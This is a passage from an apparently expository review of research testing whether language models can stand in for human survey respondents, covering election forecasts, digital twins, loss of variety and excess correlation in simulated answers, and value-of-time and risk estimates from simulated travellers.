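Most of these tests use the kinds of questions that pollsters have asked for years. Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, used a survey on a subject with little earlier data. Two of them had surveyed 420 software developers, coders and technology designers in Silicon Valley by smartphone. The survey had 25 closed-ended questions about their ethics, politics and experiences at work, and as far as the researchers knew, many of the questions were new. The researchers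 then had five AI systems produce synthetic data for the same survey: the versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek current in late 2025, and a lesser-known system called Incredible.

An outsider would not have guessed several of the human results. About 80% of the developers said they routinely faced ethical issues at work, and over half regretted the social impact of a project they had worked on. Yet 74% felt compelled to follow instructions that conflicted with their values. Liberals and conservatives had similar concerns, while self-described centrists and people with no political alignment were the least worried. Among developers on projects meant to support democracy, 68% said their products undermined the ideals they were supposed to advance.

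The synthetic data looked plausible and were more repeatable than Miklian and colleagues had expected from earlier research. But none of the five systems produced the counterintuitive findings that had made the human survey worth doing. The systems also made similar errors, so their results were closer to each other than to the human data.

Because of this clustering, agreement between several models is weak evidence that a silicon sample is accurate. Here, five sources agreed and were wrong. The clustering also seems to conflict with Ratto's finding that models distort groups differently. The two can both be true if models give similar answers for a typical developer but differ in how those answers change with race or income.

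The human survey could also be wrong. With 420 respondents, chance alone can move a percentage by 4 or 5 points, and there is no official count of programmers with regrets to check the results against. A biased sample could also have made the human results inaccurate. Still, the models could have matched the survey only by contradicting the common picture of Silicon Valley. Miklian and colleagues cite work suggesting that simulated answers reflect associations in text rather than complex human opinions, including an earlier study of German voters by von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2025). A model that works this way would do well wherever the common picture is right. Miklian and colleagues therefore recommend using synthetic surveys to find out what the conventional wisdom is, before or after the fieldwork.

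### The 2026 midterm elections

Elections provide a better check because the votes are counted, and researchers can record their predictions beforehand. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, published on 18 November, reports such a test on 14 competitive US Senate races. Verasight sells surveys of its own human panel, but the test's design was fairly generous to synthetic polls.

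The firm began with a post-stratification frame, a table with 21 million cells showing the kinds of people in the population and how many there are of each. The researchers calibrated it to the 2024 election result and to Pew's 2026 figures for party identification, and drew 1,000 personas from it for each state. They then used GPT-6-sol, a leading OpenAI model, to get the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared both the forecasts and the polling averages from the day of the freeze with preliminary returns.

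| | Synthetic polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root-mean-square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error once the lean is removed | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the first two, since the squared root-mean-square error equals the squared average lean plus the squared remaining error. About two thirds of the difference in squared error between the synthetic polls and the real ones comes from the larger lean. The model was not much worse than the polls at predicting which states would be better or worse for each party. Some of that success comes from the frame, though, because the 2024 results used in it already showed which states were more Republican.

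These errors look bigger than those in ordinary polling tests partly because they are measured in the margin between two candidates. If a candidate's true share is 50% and a poll puts it at 54%, the margin is off by 8 points. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is therefore an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share, similar to that of the best model in Verasight's first study.

Fourteen races in one year make a small sample, and a single national swing affects all of them. Verasight's evidence that real polls were more accurate is therefore only suggestive, and a difference of one correctly called winner means very little. The conclusion that synthetic polls did not beat real ones is better supported. Verasight considers elections close to a best case for the method, and even there, simulated voters were no more accurate than publicly available polling averages.

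The model also predicted the direction of group differences better than their size. Its subgroup estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with those of the CNN Voter Poll, but the simulated differences between groups were too small. The largest errors were for young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. A model can guess a loyal partisan's vote from a short description, as GPT-3 could in 2022, but campaigns spend most of their money on other voters.

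A second midterm study had a larger error, in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated one weekly wave of polling on the elections to the House of Representatives. They gave each persona a synthetic biography and memories of important events, and exposed some personas to news. The model worked through stages based on research into how people answer survey questions before answering whether the persona would vote and for whom. A statistical model turned these answers into national and district estimates.

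The richer personas shifted the estimate towards the Democrats, compared with personas that contained only demographics. Judging by the real polls, this was the right direction, but the shift was too large. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, against 8.7 in the polling average. Personas that formed their judgements from the news produced a larger Democratic lead than those that did not see it, though with a lot of uncertainty.

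The polling average can differ from the election result, and in Verasight's Senate races the polls underestimated Democrats by 3.8 points. If the House polls were off by the same amount, the true Democratic lead was about 12.5 points, and the simulation still overstated it by about 6. Jonaitis and colleagues describe a persistent leftward bias and say their comparison does not establish how accurate the method is.

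### Errors in human polls

Supporters of synthetic polls can fairly reply that human polls are also wrong. A 6.4-point error in the margin is not impressive. Buyers should compare a synthetic poll with the survey they would otherwise commission, which may not be very good.

A survey's accuracy depends a lot on how it finds respondents. Probability panels recruit people at random, while opt-in panels accept volunteers, usually for small rewards. The Pew Research Center (2023) compared the two by giving the same questionnaire to members of three panels of each kind. In practice, the choice is often limited. Miklian and colleagues, for example, needed a specialised group that no national panel covers well. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* puts the typical error at 1 to 3 points for probability panels and 5 to 6 for opt-in panels. In the same study, StatSocial claims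 an error of 3.3 points for the digital twins it sells, which it can question in under two hours. But one of its best results, an estimate within 0.7 points of the 2024 vote, was for an election whose outcome was already known. Verasight points out that such a test can't distinguish skill from memory. An error of 3.3 points on new questions would still be smaller than that of many cheap polls.

Opt-in polls also attract bogus respondents, who answer without trying to be truthful in order to collect rewards. The Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways to screen them out, and none fully worked. Matching respondents to voter records increased the error because it removed genuine people. AI makes this kind of fraud cheaper. In Pew's example, someone with five automated accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey,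 could make about $30,000 a month. A cheat on Pew's own probability panel could earn about $22 a month, because each member has one account and receives few surveys.

 A cheat on Pew's own probability panel could earn about $22 a month, because each member has one account and receives few surveys.

Some polls have no respondents. *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted on 20 October 2026 that it had been fabricating survey data. The New York Times and other aggregators had already picked up its figures. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) names fake respondents and synthetic surveys among the reasons the year was hard to poll, but maintains that polls have not got worse.

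These flaws justify a lower standard for silicon samples only if the two kinds of error behave alike. For an estimated percentage, the expected squared error is

bias² + σ²/n

where the bias is the systematic part of the error, σ² is the variance of individual answers and n is the number of respondents. A larger sample shrinks only the second term. Verasight's digital twins show how little that helps a synthetic poll. When the firm increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the average error went from 6.8 to 6.7 points, according to Verasight. On an evenly divided question, the standard error from chance would have dropped from about 2.2 points to 0.7. Nearly all of the error was systematic.

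The formula also applies to human polls. More interviews would not have removed the 3.8-point lean in the Senate polls, and a bigger opt-in sample includes more bogus respondents along with more genuine ones. So systematic errors alone don't make a model worse than a poll.

Pollsters have a better idea of where their errors come from. They can recruit at random, which keeps out most of the fraud, and they can roughly estimate the usual size of the remaining bias by comparing past polls with election results. In synthetic polls, newer models and more detailed personas have not reliably reduced the error, and its direction varies. Verasight's simulated voters were too Republican, while those of Jonaitis and colleagues were far more Democratic than the polls, so correcting the second poll for the lean found in the first would have made it worse.

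Synthetic polls also depend on human ones. Verasight needed Pew's survey figures to build its personas, and much of the information models have about public opinion comes from published polls. When those polls are wrong, a model can repeat their errors and add new ones. Innovating for the Public Good found that Wedgewood's invented figures had appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 midterm races.

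The defence of silicon samples is strongest when the question is a familiar national one, the alternative is a cheap opt-in poll, and an error of 4 or 5 points would not change the decision. It is much weaker for subgroups, because the user has no respondents from the group to check the sample against. Pew concedes that AI may become better at imitating survey answers, but a client would still need a human survey to find out when it had improved.

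## Individuals, variety and the links between answers

Most survey research needs more than a correct national percentage. Sociologists fit regressions to find out what kinds of people hold an opinion, and marketing departments sort customers into segments. Both depend on how respondents differ and on which answers occur together in one person. A silicon sample can get these patterns badly wrong even when its overall percentages are right.

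### Too little variety among similar people

People with similar backgrounds and values still disagree. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much of that disagreement remains in simulated answers. They turned 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, into personas. Each persona consisted of the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 personal values, such as how much they care about nature or tradition. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, two smaller models from 2025, answered 15 questions for each persona, on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change.

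The researchers used a regression to predict the answers from the attributes. The attributes explained 19% of the variance in real people's answers, and the other 81% was unexplained disagreement. In GPT-5-mini's answers, the unexplained variance was only 15% of the human variance, and in Gemini's it was about a quarter. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the persona determines the simulated answer much more strongly than the same attributes determine a real person's.

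Some of the human disagreement is noise, since people misread questions or would answer differently on another day. But even if noise made up half the variance in human answers, the profile would predict only about 38% of the rest, compared with 73% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers. Running the prompts again restores little of the missing variety. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was 12% of the variation that the profiles leave unexplained among people.

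The models' answers also depended on different attributes from people's. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers, about 70% of GPT-5-mini's and a third of people's. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential attribute for each of the 15 questions, the second most influential took its place on 13 of them.

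In *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) reported a similar loss of variety in answers from pre-2025 models. They found that language models misportray identity groups and also flatten them, making the simulated members of a group too much alike. A company that asks simulated members of a minority about a product may therefore get the same opinion repeatedly, when real members would disagree.

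Missing variety makes regression results look more precise than they are. The standard error of a coefficient depends on how widely the answers scatter around the regression's predictions, and in GPT-5-mini's answers that scatter is too small by a factor of about 2.3. A thousand simulated respondents would therefore seem to give the precision of about 5,500 real ones. Segmenting the same data would mostly recover the attributes used to create the personas, because little else varies. Suchecki and Florès accept synthetic respondents for comparing broad segments but not for studying differences within a segment.

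### Predicting one particular person

Models given only short descriptions are also poor at predicting individuals. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used records of more than 480,000 respondents from over 30 countries and found that models were only 30–40% accurate when simulating individuals.

A much longer description might supply what a short one leaves out. Park and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer question 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each, then put the transcripts, averaging 6,500 words, into the prompts. In the first version of their study, from November 2024, the twins' accuracy on the General Social Survey was 85% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. On the same measure, the questionnaire-based twins in Twin-2K-500 scored 88%, with a raw accuracy of 72%. By these figures, asking a twin seemed nearly as good as asking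 the person again.

Peng and colleagues, who include some of the creators of Twin-2K-500, then gave the twins a harder test. They invited the people in that dataset back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and misinformation, and several used newly designed experiments that could not have been in any model's training data. Each twin was GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with one person's entire record in the prompt, about 128,000 characters of answers to more than 500 questions.

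The twins' accuracy in these studies was about 75%, but the correlation between their answers and the people's was only about 0.2. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins did contain a little information about individuals. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

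Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because people's answers are often close together. Suppose half of all people answer 5 on a seven-point scale and half answer 6, and each twin picks 5 or 6 at random. The average error is half a point out of a possible six, so accuracy is 92%, but the correlation is zero.

A correlation of 0.2 is of little use for picking out individuals. If a firm used such twins to find the half of its customers who are keenest on a product, about 56% of its picks would be right, compared with 50% for random picks, assuming bell-shaped distributions. Using the twins' answers in a regression in place of an unmeasured variable would shrink that variable's apparent effect. A true correlation of 0.5 with some outcome would appear as about 0.1 if the twins' errors were unrelated to that outcome.

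Part of the problem is that people are hard to predict. In the European data, Suchecki and Florès's best prediction from the 31 attributes correlated with people's actual answers at about 0.44. The two language models, given the same attributes, reached correlations of 0.28 and 0.26.

But digital twins can do better than 0.2. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey with over 900 questions and answers per person in its 2023 wave. On 183 questions left out of the prompt, the best correlation was 0.59. With twins that good, about 70% of the firm's picks would be right. The most likely reason for the difference is that the test questions came from the same survey as the answers in the prompt. A model can predict a lot about someone's job from other answers about their work and family, but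 much less about their reaction to a new experiment.

The revised results of Park and colleagues suggest the same thing. The interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions, and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. But in five economic games with real money at stake, adding interviews and survey answers to the prompt didn't improve predictions of people's choices. None of the prompted twins clearly predicted those choices better than the group average did.

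### Five distortions in digital twins

Peng and colleagues also described five distortions in the twins' answers. One is insufficient individuation, which means that the twins stay too close to the model's default answers. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They differed from the answers of the same model with no persona by 17.5% of the scale on average, and from those of the people they represented by 25.2%. Another distortion is stereotyping, which means that the twins rely too much on demographics. Although they had hundreds of other answers to draw on, their answers differed by an average of only 13.2% from those of personas given 14 demographic facts.

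These comparisons are slightly biased against the twins, because human answers contain noise that no model can predict, while two personas run on the same model share its tendencies. Park and colleagues made a similar comparison with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, and found the same fault in their demographic personas, which matched the answer of the model with no persona 75% of the time and the real person's answer 61% of the time. When the prompt included interviews and survey answers, the figures were 64% and 73%, so the richer information made those twins resemble the person more than the model with no persona.

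Representation bias means that accuracy differs between groups. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Some of this difference may come from the respondents, who also vary in how consistently they answer. Park and colleagues found that, for twins based on both interviews and survey answers, accuracy gaps by education and income were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency.

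Peng and colleagues include several differences under ideological biases. The twins trusted other people more than the human participants did, were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. Hyper-rationality means that the twins' answers show more knowledge and better reasoning than the humans' answers. The twins tended to score perfectly on questions with correct answers. They showed the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data described the classic experiment. Richer personas don't seem to reduce hyper-rationality. Of the eight statistical distortions that Park and colleagues measured, it was the only one that interviews and survey answers did not reduce.

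### Links between one person's answers

An American who favours stricter gun laws is more likely to favour legal abortion, but many people hold only one of these views. Political scientists call the strength of such links constraint. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared constraint in 28 models with constraint in the 2024 General Social Survey, using 52 attitude questions. One of their measures was the share of the variation in answers that lies along a single dimension, the first principal component. If everybody's views lined up perfectly from left to right, this share would be 100%.

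Constraint was substantially higher among the simulated respondents than among real people. The models put too much weight on the main dimension and lacked the secondary patterns found in human opinion. Barrie and Cerina's abstract gives no sizes for these differences, but Park and colleagues measured similar quantities on their own participants:

| | Demographic personas | Interviews and survey answers | Real people |
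|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation on the main dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

A lack of variety among similar respondents almost automatically produces excess constraint. Suppose that a person's ideology affects two answers and that the other influences on each answer are unrelated. The correlation between the answers is then 0.19 if ideology explains 19% of the variance of each, and 0.73 if it explains 73%. These are the shares that the whole profile explained for real Europeans and for GPT-5-mini, respectively. Barrie and Cerina's results fit this account, since holding the persona's traits constant reduced constraint far more in the models' answers than in people's. Suchecki and Florès also found that the models' answers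 to their 15 questions varied along about five effective dimensions, while human answers varied along nearly ten.

Models simplify the facts of people's lives in the same way. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang et al., 2026) introduces SSDataBench, a benchmark built from seven surveys on subjects such as income, marriage, health and attitudes. Four of the surveys follow the same people over time, so the benchmark can also test whether simulated life events occur in realistic sequences. Xie and colleagues tested 15 models, which tended to reduce the variety of real lives to a few simple types when the prompt contained little information about a person.

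Generating several respondents in one request makes the links between answers even stronger. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, had two open-weight models answer for 2,000 Europeans, with one or ten people per request. The average strength of the correlations was 0.19 among real people and about 0.36 for both models with one person per request. With ten, it rose to 0.46 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.60 for Llama-3.3-70B, although the order of the correlations from weak to strong still resembled the human one. According to Robinson, some applied studies, including the Silicon Valley survey by Miklian and colleagues, request dozens of respondents together.

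Robinson showed in another experiment that earlier answers in the same request can cause this kind of distortion. The prompt contained the body mass index and daily sitting time of nine respondents, and the model generated a tenth. When the heavier people among the nine sat for longer, the correlation between the two values was 0.96 across many tenth respondents generated by Qwen. Robinson then re-paired the same values so that the heavier people sat less, and the correlation became −0.67.

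In a regression with one predictor, the slope equals the correlation when both variables are standardized. A typical slope in Robinson's simulated European data would therefore be about twice as steep as in the human data, or three times as steep when Llama simulated ten people per request. With several predictors, coefficients can be too high or too low, because predictors that are too closely correlated overlap in the variation they explain. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online overview of such research, 48% of the coefficients in the 2024 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo by Bisbee and colleagues were wrong, and some had the opposite sign.

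Other links are too weak in the models' answers. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), real people's numeracy correlated at about 0.28 with their answers to an Allais problem, a choice between gambles that tests whether preferences are consistent. The correlation was about 0.11 for an OpenAI model given demographic personas. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which simulated respondents overstated the link between believing misinformation and intending to share it. Regressions on the simulated data also gave too little weight to the characteristics of people's social networks, which accounted for most of the association in the human data.

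Researchers can't fix all this by weakening every correlation. Robinson tried several corrections on simulated census data about workers in Massachusetts. One brought Qwen's correlations closer to the human ones but raised the average error in the regression coefficients from 0.03 to 0.12.

### How well simulated respondents cover real ones

Correlations describe pairs of questions, so they don't show whether a sample contains anyone who resembles a given real person across the whole questionnaire. Kumagae and Kaneko designed the respondent coverage gap (RCG) to measure this. They treat each respondent as a list of answers to 100 questions. The difference between two respondents on a question is 0 if they give the same answer and at most 1 if they don't. The distance between them is the average of these differences.

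For each real person, the researchers find the nearest simulated respondent and record the distance. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which only the worst-covered 5% of people exceed. Finally, they divide it by the same percentile of the distances between each real person and the nearest other real person:

RCG = d₉₅(human → simulated) / d₉₅(human → human)

A ratio of 1 means the simulated sample covers real people as well as another human sample of the same size would. A ratio of 1.3 means the distance is 30% larger. Kumagae and Kaneko calculated the ratio within groups of Americans who shared certain attributes, such as women in their thirties, comparing 100 real people with 100 simulated ones each time. They tested three statistical methods and six models, including small versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1.

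| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, adjusted to the human shares | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

Independent draws beat the models because they spread the simulated respondents out, even though they give a simulated person's belief in God no connection to that person's belief in heaven. Suppose 70% of a group say yes to each of 100 questions, and one member says no to 60 of them. If a model always gives the typical answer, yes, every simulated respondent differs from that member on 60 questions. If the answers of 100 simulated respondents are instead drawn independently at the group's rates, the nearest respondent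 would differ on only about 42.

A Gaussian copula gets closer because it also uses the links between questions. For each simulated respondent, it draws 100 random numbers that are correlated in the same way as the human answers, then converts each number into an answer so that the overall shares match the human ones. If people who say no to one question tend to say no to others, the copula will also generate some respondents who mostly say no.

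The statistical methods had a big advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people the methods were meant to cover. The researchers therefore treat these methods as reference points rather than direct competitors. They also gave the models part of this advantage by adjusting each model's answers to the human shares for every question. With this adjustment, all six models beat independent draws, but none beat the copula (last row of the table).

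The models also failed in different ways. Simulated respondents from Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 4 and Gemini Flash-Lite stayed close to typical people and failed to cover others. Kumagae and Kaneko link this pattern to the flattening described by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss instead produced some combinations of answers unusually far from any real person's. Changing the temperature made little difference. The full-size GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were slightly better than independent draws on a subset of the election data, but still worse than the copula.

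Larger samples improved coverage only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real people in part of the World Values Survey data, independent draws reached a ratio of 1.00, while three open-weight models still had ratios between 1.09 and 1.13.

For a firm looking for market segments, poor coverage means that some kinds of customers are missing from the data. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* reports a severe case. Personas based on real users' histories ranked individual items fairly well, with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85. But personas in the same group were much more alike than matched real users, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.99 compared with 0.56 to 0.68 (1 means the same pattern of preferences). Fewer than 10% of the real users had a simulated persona close to them.

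## Travel and risk choices

Transport planners survey people to find out how much of one thing they will give up for another, such as money for time. The benefit of a road that saves drivers ten minutes depends on what those minutes are worth to them, but few drivers could name a figure. Researchers therefore ask people to choose between journeys, such as a slow free road and a fast toll road, and infer the value of time from their choices. A language model can be given the same choices. Its answers may match people's on which road is more popular but imply a very different value for an hour.

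### From choices to preferences

The usual tool is the multinomial logit model, a choice model that the economist Daniel McFadden set out in 1974. It gives each option a utility, a number for how attractive the option is to the traveller. For a journey j that takes tⱼ minutes and costs cⱼ dollars, the utility is

Uⱼ = β_time · tⱼ + β_cost · cⱼ + εⱼ

The coefficients β_time and β_cost are the weights the traveller gives to each minute and each dollar. Both are normally negative, because people dislike delay and expense. The last term, ε, covers everything the researcher can't observe, such as a dislike of the bends in one road or a moment of inattention. The traveller picks the option with the highest utility.

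If the ε terms are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution, which looks like a slightly lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing option j has a simple form:

Pⱼ = exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ)

Here V is the utility without ε, and the sum runs over all the options. Software searches for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable.

The value of travel time is the ratio β_time / β_cost. Suppose the coefficients are −0.04 per minute and −0.20 per dollar. An extra minute then lowers the traveller's utility by 0.04 and an extra dollar lowers it by 0.20, so the traveller would pay up to 0.04 / 0.20 = $0.20 to avoid a minute of travel, or $12 an hour.

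The willingness to pay for a feature is its coefficient divided by the cost coefficient. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses this method on models that act as travel assistants and compares the results with human figures from the economics literature. Market researchers use the same method in conjoint experiments on products.

### Why raw coefficients are not comparable

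If the same traveller can choose between a free road that takes 40 minutes and a toll road that takes 20, the 20 minutes saved are worth $4 at $12 an hour. The table shows how often this traveller would take the toll road, and how often a second traveller with coefficients ten times as large (−0.4 and −2.0) would take it.

| Toll | First traveller | Second traveller |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 55% | 88% |
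| $4 | 50% | 50% |
| $5 | 45% | 12% |

Both travellers value an hour at $12 and are indifferent at a toll of $4, but the second chooses much more consistently. Choices show only how large the coefficients are relative to the noise in ε, because multiplying both by the same number would leave every choice unchanged. The logit model therefore fixes the amount of noise at a standard level. As a result, a respondent who chooses consistently gets large coefficients, and one who often wavers gets small ones.

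This matters for language models because they tend to give similar answers when asked the same question again. For example, GPT-5-mini's answers to opinion questions varied little when Suchecki and Florès ran the same personas three times. If a model's cost coefficient is ten times the human one, the model may be ten times as sensitive to cost, or it may have the same preferences as people and a tenth of their noise. In the second case, the time coefficient would also be ten times too large, but the ratio of the two coefficients would still be correct, so researchers have to compare ratios.

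The temperature setting can change the coefficients too, because it turns exp(V) into exp(V/T) in the logit formula. If a model's probabilities follow that formula, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles every coefficient but leaves the value of time unchanged.

The ratio of the time coefficient to the cost coefficient gives a precise value of time only if the language model's choices contain some noise. If the model always takes a toll road that saves 20 minutes when the toll is $3 and never when it is $5, larger coefficients always fit its choices better, so the software can't produce a stable estimate. The researcher learns only that the model's value of time is between $9 and $15 an hour. Testing more tolls between $3 and $5 would narrow the range.

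A correct ratio is enough for a cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies the hours saved by the value of an hour, but not for a traffic forecast. In the example, when the toll rises from $3 to $5, the toll road's share falls by 10 percentage points among travellers like the first and by 76 points among travellers like the second. An operator who set the toll using simulated drivers of the second kind would expect the increase to drive away nearly all customers.

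### What an hour is worth to GPT-4o

Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, measured the value of time in the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their questions came from a 2001 study by Calfee and colleagues, in which people ranked 13 versions of a car journey from best to worst. The versions differed in time, cost and whether there were trucks on the road. For example, one was free and took 40 minutes on a road with trucks, while another cost $4 and took 10 minutes on a road without them. A second list had 13 longer journeys with times and costs in similar proportions.

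A ranking contains more information than a single choice. The rank-ordered logit model treats it as a series of choices, in which the respondent picks the best of 13 options, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of 12 logit probabilities:

P(ranking) = Πₕ [ exp(V₍ₕ₎) / Σₘ≥ₕ exp(V₍ₘ₎) ], for h = 1 to 12

V₍ₕ₎ is the utility of the option in place h, and the sum covers that option and all those ranked below it.

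Yan and colleagues used a full factorial design, testing every combination of the factors they varied. The persona earned $15, $25, $35 or $50 an hour, was male or female, was in their twenties or fifties, and had either finished high school or taken a degree. The trip was for business, commuting, leisure or personal reasons. They ran each of these 128 combinations at six price levels and collected 60 rankings for each of the resulting 768 cases, all zero-shot and at temperature 1.

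With the original prices, GPT-4o's average value of time was $7.92 an hour. The human estimates from 2001, adjusted for inflation, run from $6.02 to $10.56.

| Hourly wage | Value of an hour | As a share of the wage |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $6.74 | 45% |
| $25 | $7.80 | 31% |
| $35 | $8.38 | 24% |
| $50 | $8.77 | 18% |
| People in the 2001 study | $6.02–10.56 | 14–26% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the model's overall trade-off between time and money is very similar to the human one. Its dollar figures fall inside the human range at every wage, but the value of time increases by only 30% across the table while the wage more than triples. Economists express this relationship as an income elasticity, the percentage by which the value of time changes when income changes by 1%. GPT-4o's was between 0.16 and 0.27 at the six price levels, which Yan and colleagues describe as significantly lower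 than in studies of people. Doubling someone's income raises the value of their time by about 16% at an elasticity of 0.22 and by 41% at 0.5.

A city that used these simulated drivers to plan a toll would misjudge who would pay it. Those earning $15 an hour would seem willing to give up almost half of an hour's wages to save an hour of travel, which would make them seem nearly as willing to pay as drivers earning over three times as much.

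In GPT-4o's answers, the value of travel time was 10 to 14% lower for leisure trips than for business trips, and 5 to 11% lower for personal trips. The value for commuting was close to that for business trips, which makes sense because both are connected to work. Male personas had values 3 to 7% higher than female ones. Yan and colleagues point out that income and trip purpose affect the value in the same direction as in human studies. However, the income elasticity was nearly the same for every purpose, while among people it differs between business trips, commuting and other travel.

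### How prices in the question change the answer

Yan and colleagues used six price levels and describe each by its average trade-off ratio, the extra cost of an option divided by the time it saves. In the 2001 lists, saving an hour cost $6.60 on average. They also built a version with more modern prices, based on Californian express-lane tolls, in which saving an hour cost $29.10. For the other four levels, they multiplied all the costs in that version by one third, two thirds, four thirds and five thirds.

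GPT-4o's value of time rose with these prices. Yan and colleagues count this as another similarity to people, whose estimated value of time also depends on the trade-offs in a survey. They do not compare the size of the effect with that in people, though, and in GPT-4o it is very large. Their regression results imply the following values for one persona, a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business.

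| Average price of an hour in the options | GPT-4o's value of an hour |
|---|---|
| $6.60 | $8.00 |
| $9.70 | $10.90 |
| $19.40 | $20.10 |
| $29.10 | $27.60 |
| $38.80 | $34.10 |
| $48.50 | $43.00 |

The last five rows all use the same 13 journeys at different prices. A traveller who valued an hour at $12 would rank the expensive options lower as prices rose, and the estimated value of time would stay at $12 an hour. A traveller who ignored the dollar amounts and looked only at which options were cheap or expensive relative to the others would give the same ranking every time. This traveller's estimate would end up five times as high, because the costs did. GPT-4o's estimate rose by a factor of about 3.9, so its rankings were closer to the second traveller's.

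The match with the human figures is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The people in the 2001 study and the model were both given lists in which saving an hour cost about $6.60, and the model's estimates are generally close to whatever price is listed. At modern toll prices, the same persona would pay more than her hourly wage to save an hour. People might also have given higher values if they had seen higher prices, but Calfee and colleagues tested only the original lists. Researchers would need to test people at several price levels to find out whether GPT-4o is unusual.

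In December 2025, Yan and colleagues revised the paper to cover three models. Only some had an average value of time similar to the human average. All three responded to income, trip purpose and trade-off ratios in broadly human ways, but the strength of the context's effect, and sometimes its direction, differed between models. Yan and colleagues are also more cautious in the revised abstract, where they warn that the sizes of the models' trade-offs need rigorous validation before anyone applies them.

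Language models seem to get the direction of an effect right fairly easily. HeiGIT's *New paper “Simulating Parking Choices Using Large Language Models”* describes experiments in which the small model GPT-4o mini traded the price of a parking space against time, and its willingness to pay increased with the driver's income. The experiments compared the model with earlier findings about parking and had no human sample of their own, so they can't show whether the amounts were right. A city needs to know how much more richer drivers will pay to park nearby, since anyone who has read about economics could predict that they pay more.

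### Lotteries in four cities

Travellers also face risk when they choose, for example, between a route that is usually quick but sometimes jammed and one that always takes the same time. Researchers often measure people's attitudes to risk with simple lotteries. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected lottery choices from four earlier transport surveys, covering 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing. They then gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model also from 2024, each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and had each model answer as that person.

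In Sydney and Hong Kong, people made nine choices between a gamble and a sure amount. In Dhaka and Nanjing, they made ten choices between a mild gamble and a wilder one, such as 6 or 8 against 1 or 20. Song and colleagues described the choices with a formula for the utility of a sum of money x:

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r)

The number r measures aversion to risk. At r = 0, a gamble is worth its average payoff. When r is above 0, each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, so a gamble is worth less than its average payoff. When r is below 0, the gamble is worth more than that average.

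| | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

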